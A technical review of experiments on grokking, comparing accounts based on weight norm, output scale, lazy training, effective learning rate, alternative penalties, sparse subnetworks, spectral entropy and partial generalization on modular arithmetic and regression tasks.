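Kumar and colleagues multiplied a network's output by a constant, the output scale s, without changing the starting weights. If large starting weights delay generalization by making training lazy, a large s should cause the same delay at an ordinary weight norm, and a small s should remove the delay at a large norm.

A single unit with output s × v × max(0, u × x) shows why. Suppose that x = 1 and that fitting the data requires the output to rise by 1.

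| Starting u and v | s | Required change in u × v | Growth of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | From 1 to 2 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | From 100 to 101 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100 | From 1 to 1.01 | 0.5% |

In a two-layer network, making the weights ten times as large has the same effect here as setting s to 100, so s has the same effect as α². Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on a regression task, where the final test loss and the distance the weights moved relative to their starting size both depended on the product s × α².

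Kumar and colleagues make two adjustments so that runs with different values of s can be compared fairly. They subtract the network's random starting output so that the output begins at zero for every s, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' modular addition runs. They also divide the learning rate η by s², because multiplying the output by s makes the gradient on each weight s times as large and makes each change in a weight move the output s times as far. Without this division, the output would change s² times as fast, and a difference in the delay could simply reflect that difference in speed.

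They then revisited cases where Liu and colleagues had induced grokking with large starting weights. In the teacher-student task, the student started with twice the standard norm. With that starting norm held fixed, a smaller s removed the delay and a larger s lengthened it. On MNIST, the delay shrank steadily as s fell and was gone at s = 0.0001. For comparison, an s of about 0.0014 would cancel the enlarged starting output in Liu and colleagues' MNIST setup.

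A network can therefore start far outside the supposed shell and still generalize promptly. These results rule out the claim that a large starting norm in itself causes grokking. Large starting weights could still cause it by making the output large relative to the targets, so that tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training data.

### When lazy training fails

Lazy training delays generalization only if the network's starting features suit the task poorly. In the regression task, the network has to learn the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. It would need on the order of D² examples with its random starting features, but only about D if it can adapt them. Between these amounts, a lazy network can fit its training data and still fail on new data until its features change. Kumar and colleagues saw no generalization with 50 examples, grokking with 120, and almost no delay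 with 500.

Another experiment kept the starting scale the same and changed only the labels. The network generalized at once when its starting features could easily fit the labels. It grokked when the labels suited those features less well, and it never generalized on the least suitable labels. Initialization scale alone therefore does not determine whether a network groks.

Output scale also controlled the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where grokking almost disappeared at s = 0.15. Lazy training is a less convincing explanation there, because the transformer leaves the lazy regime long before it generalizes. Under softmax cross-entropy, s is also the inverse of the temperature, so at s = 0.15 (a temperature of about 6.7) the network must produce raw outputs about 6.7 times as large to be equally confident. This keeps the gradient from vanishing so soon after memorization, and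 it increases the weight-decay penalty for maintaining memorized answers. Either effect could shorten the delay without changing how lazy the training is.

The correction to η is also less suitable for this transformer. It follows from plain gradient descent, whereas the size of AdamW's steps depends little on the size of the gradient. Changing η in AdamW would also change the weight decay per step, ηλ.

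To test their suggestion that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training, Kumar and colleagues also varied weight decay (λ) and output scale (s) in the transformer. With s = 0.5 and λ = 1, the delay was long. Raising λ to 5 removed it, and raising s to 1.4 with λ still at 5 brought it back.

The favourable-norm account could explain the last step by letting w_c depend on s. If a network's output grows as the cube of its norm, making s 2.8 times as large lowers the norm needed for the same outputs by a factor of about 1.4, so the weights have further to shrink. But by the shrinkage formula, this adds only ln 1.4/(ηλ), or about 70 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 5, too few to restore a long delay. The norm relative to the outputs the task requires may still matter, but shrinkage alone does not explain its effect here.

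### Effective learning rate

Large weights also change direction more slowly. A step of length 0.1 can turn a weight vector of length 1 by almost 6 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only about 0.6 degrees. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) that this is how the norm influences grokking. On their account, a network generalizes once its updates are large enough, relative to its weights, to change its features.

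The effective learning rate has an exact definition for networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a common factor. Doubling the weights of such a network halves the gradient, and the step must be twice as long to rotate the weights by the same angle. Plain gradient descent therefore needs four times the learning rate, so its effective learning rate is η/w², where η is the learning rate and w is the weight norm. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is η/w.

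Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117, for a million steps. They swept the learning rate η and weight decay λ, both with the norm free and with the weights periodically rescaled to their original norm. Without LayerNorm, the rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across random seeds, while the free networks needed strong weight decay to do so. In the free networks, η also had a stronger effect than λ. They conclude that the effective learning rate is responsible for grokking, not the norm on its own.

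The researchers could also control when a network generalized. They trained rescaled networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, then raised the rate. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and led to generalization, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. Since rescaling kept the norm roughly constant, a fall in the total norm cannot explain the timing.

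Large relative updates were not always enough for generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm, the rescaled networks failed to generalize at all. LayerNorm made the inputs to attention much larger than at the start of ordinary training, so each attention head put nearly all its weight on a few inputs and became hard to train. Without rescaling, a network can correct this by shrinking the weights that compute attention, but rescaling prevented that. The networks generalized once Lyle and colleagues applied weight decay to LayerNorm's own scale parameters, so the size of particular signals still mattered even though the total norm did not. The experiments with a delayed rise in η used this version.

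### Comparing the two clamp designs

Truong and colleagues present their June 2026 clamp results as a reply to this argument. The delay changed about 19-fold with the held norm but only about twofold with η. Three conditions from that experiment allow a more direct comparison, because η/w can be calculated for each.

| Held norm | η | η/w (× 10⁻⁵) | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.001 | 2.2 | 1,492 |
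| 71.0 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 27,925 |
| 71.0 | 0.008 | 11.3 | 16,893 |

If the effective learning rate alone set the delay, the networks in the last row should have generalized first. They had about five times the effective learning rate of those in the first row but took 11 times as long. In this network, the norm must also act in some other way.

The two designs test different things. Lyle and colleagues kept the weights near one norm and tested whether large updates could produce generalization there, but they did not compare networks held at different norms with the same effective learning rate. Their rescaling also stopped the norm from growing during memorization. If that kept the norm lower than it would otherwise have been, Truong and colleagues' delay law predicts faster generalization. The rescaled networks' quick generalization is therefore compatible with both accounts.

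Truong and colleagues varied the norm directly, but in their network this also changes the size of the outputs. The network applies three weight matrices in sequence, so multiplying the norm by 1.53 multiplies the outputs by roughly 3.6 if the proportions among the weights stay the same. The clamp results rule out the effective learning rate as the only cause of the delay, but they cannot separate the norm's effect from that of the output scale.

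Truong and colleagues claim that the norm controls when grokking occurs only where it sets the scale of the network's function. This claim is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' results, and it allows for the effective learning rate to affect timing in networks with LayerNorm.

### Penalties on other properties

Weight decay favours solutions with a small Euclidean norm, but other penalties can produce the same kind of delay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* proves a general version of the two-phase result. Under its assumptions, training with a weak penalty first fits the data near the starting point and then reduces the penalized quantity over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If reducing that quantity leads to the true rule, the network groks. A delay that scales this way is therefore not evidence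 that the Euclidean norm is special.

A small example shows how the choice of penalty matters. Suppose the true rule outputs the second of two inputs, so its coefficients are (0, 1), and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 2.

| Coefficients that fit | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | Correct on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | No |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

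The first solution has the smallest Euclidean norm of all that fit the example, so very weak weight decay leads to the wrong rule. The second has the smallest sum of absolute values, so a weak penalty on that sum leads to the right rule.

The paper tested this on a larger problem with 30 training examples and 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero. A weak penalty on absolute values recovered the coefficients long after the model had fitted its data. Weight decay did not recover them at any starting scale.

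The paper proves that waiting longer would not have helped. Thirty examples contain no information about the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the other 70 dimensions, and weight decay drives the model's coefficients in those dimensions to zero. For randomly drawn examples, the missing part accounts for 70% of the vector's squared length on average. Large starting weights and slow shrinkage, the two ingredients of the original recipe, are therefore not sufficient for grokking.

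In the paper's experiments, large starting weights with weak decay were enough to cause grokking in the same linear model when each coefficient was written as a product of several weights. With two weights per product, shrinking the weights reduces the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in Lyu and colleagues' linear classifier. Whether a small weight norm helps depends on the task and on how the network turns its weights into a function.

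The Euclidean norm also predicted generalization poorly in a neural network. The paper trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with a penalty on absolute values and no weight decay. Test accuracy improved late, as it does with weight decay, but the Euclidean norm rose. Weight decay can therefore explain grokking only in networks and tasks where solutions with a small Euclidean norm also follow the true rule.

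### Sparse subnetworks with the same starting norm

A network might also generalize late because it takes a long time to find which connections to use. To test this, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized. They then removed the 60% of its weights that had ended up smallest, reset the others to their original random values and trained again. Test accuracy in this sparse network, which they call a "grokked ticket", rose almost together with training accuracy.

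The sparse network starts with a smaller norm because it has fewer weights. If the surviving 40% of weights were of average size at the start, the sparse network's norm would be √0.4, or about 0.63, times that of the full network. To test whether the smaller norm explained the result, Minegishi and colleagues trained full networks from the same starting norm as the sparse one. These networks did not generalize faster than usual.

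That comparison matches the norm only at the start, which makes it weaker than it looks. Minegishi and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values at which Truong and colleagues found that smaller starting weights made no lasting difference. A full network with small starting weights can grow while it memorizes. In the sparse network, 60% of the weights stay at zero, which could keep its norm lower during the whole run.

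A second control partly addresses this objection. Minegishi and colleagues used other standard pruning methods to make networks with the same number of weights, and these did not generalize faster either. They should have if having fewer weights were enough, whether by limiting the norm or in some other way, so the choice of connections matters.

The timing of the pruning supports the same conclusion. Subnetworks taken before the original network had generalized, at around 25,000 passes through the data, never generalized fully when retrained, but those taken later did. Minegishi and colleagues also turned a memorizing network into a generalizing one by selecting which weights to keep, without changing their values.

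The norm may still affect how long an ordinary network takes to find good connections, because these experiments supply the connections in advance and so remove the search whose duration the norm is supposed to control. They do show that a small starting norm is not what makes the sparse networks fast.

### Spectral entropy with the norm matched

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a change in the network's internal signals drives generalization. The study measured how evenly the variation among examples is spread over different directions in the 128 signals that enter the last layer of a one-layer transformer. This measure, normalized spectral entropy, is 1 if the spread is perfectly even and 0 if all the variation lies along one direction.

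In ten networks trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at generalization. An even spread over about 19 of the 128 directions would give an entropy of 0.609. In every run, a rapid fall in entropy preceded generalization, by an average of 1,020 steps.

One experiment tested whether the fall in entropy matters by replacing each example's signals during training with a mixture of 90% its own signals and 10% another example's, which kept the entropy higher. A further set of runs also rescaled the weights so that the norm changed as it does without mixing.

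| Condition | Runs that generalized | Mean steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixed signals | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixed signals, norm matched to ordinary training | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Matching the norm did not remove the delay, so mixing does not act by changing the norm. The paper also concludes that entropy, not the norm, is the primary driver of the delay, but the experiment can't support that comparison. Because both groups had the same norm, the result shows that something else can also delay generalization, but not what would happen if the norm differed. The clamp experiments tested that directly, and the effect was large.

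Mixing may also slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy, since it adds part of another example to each one. The paper acknowledges that mixing may alter the gradients and Adam's running averages.

Entropy also has problems as an explanation. The proposed threshold of 0.609 is an average over runs, and individual networks generalized at values from 0.584 to 0.654, so some generalized before their entropy fell to the threshold. Low entropy is also not enough for generalization. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The paper suggests that such networks lack attention's bias toward the rotation-based solution. But the two-layer networks in the June clamp experiments also had no attention and generalized on the same modulus, so the type of network does not fully explain the failure.

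One measurement from this study is evidence against a simple norm threshold. In ordinary training, the norm rose and then levelled off before the networks generalized, even with λ = 1. The same research group had recorded a steep fall in the norm in a similar transformer trained on half the table. So the relation between norm and generalization can change with the amount of training data, even at the same η and λ.

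### Partial grokking

The amount of data also creates a problem for explanations that rely mainly on the starting weights. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data might improve late but only partly, and they found such cases, which they call semi-grokking. Test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training data, then levelled off well short of 100%.

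On a strong reading of the initialization account, the network fails at first only because its weight norm starts too large or grows too large during memorization, so it should generalize fully once it reaches the favourable norm. Varma and colleagues' comparison of two mechanisms explains partial generalization more naturally. Near the critical amount of data, memorizing and generalizing need similar amounts of norm to produce the same outputs, so weight decay puts little pressure on the network to favour one completely over the other.

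Liu and colleagues' account allows for imperfect generalization, because in their measured curves the lowest achievable test loss depends on the size of the training set. But then the data determine how well the network finally generalizes, and the starting norm determines at most how long that takes.

Varma and colleagues also took networks that had already generalized and continued training them, with weight decay, on much smaller training sets. Test accuracy fell. The relative norms of the two mechanisms can explain this drop, because memorizing a few examples takes a smaller norm than representing the general rule. Large starting weights cannot account for it, since the networks began the second stage with weights that already solved the task.
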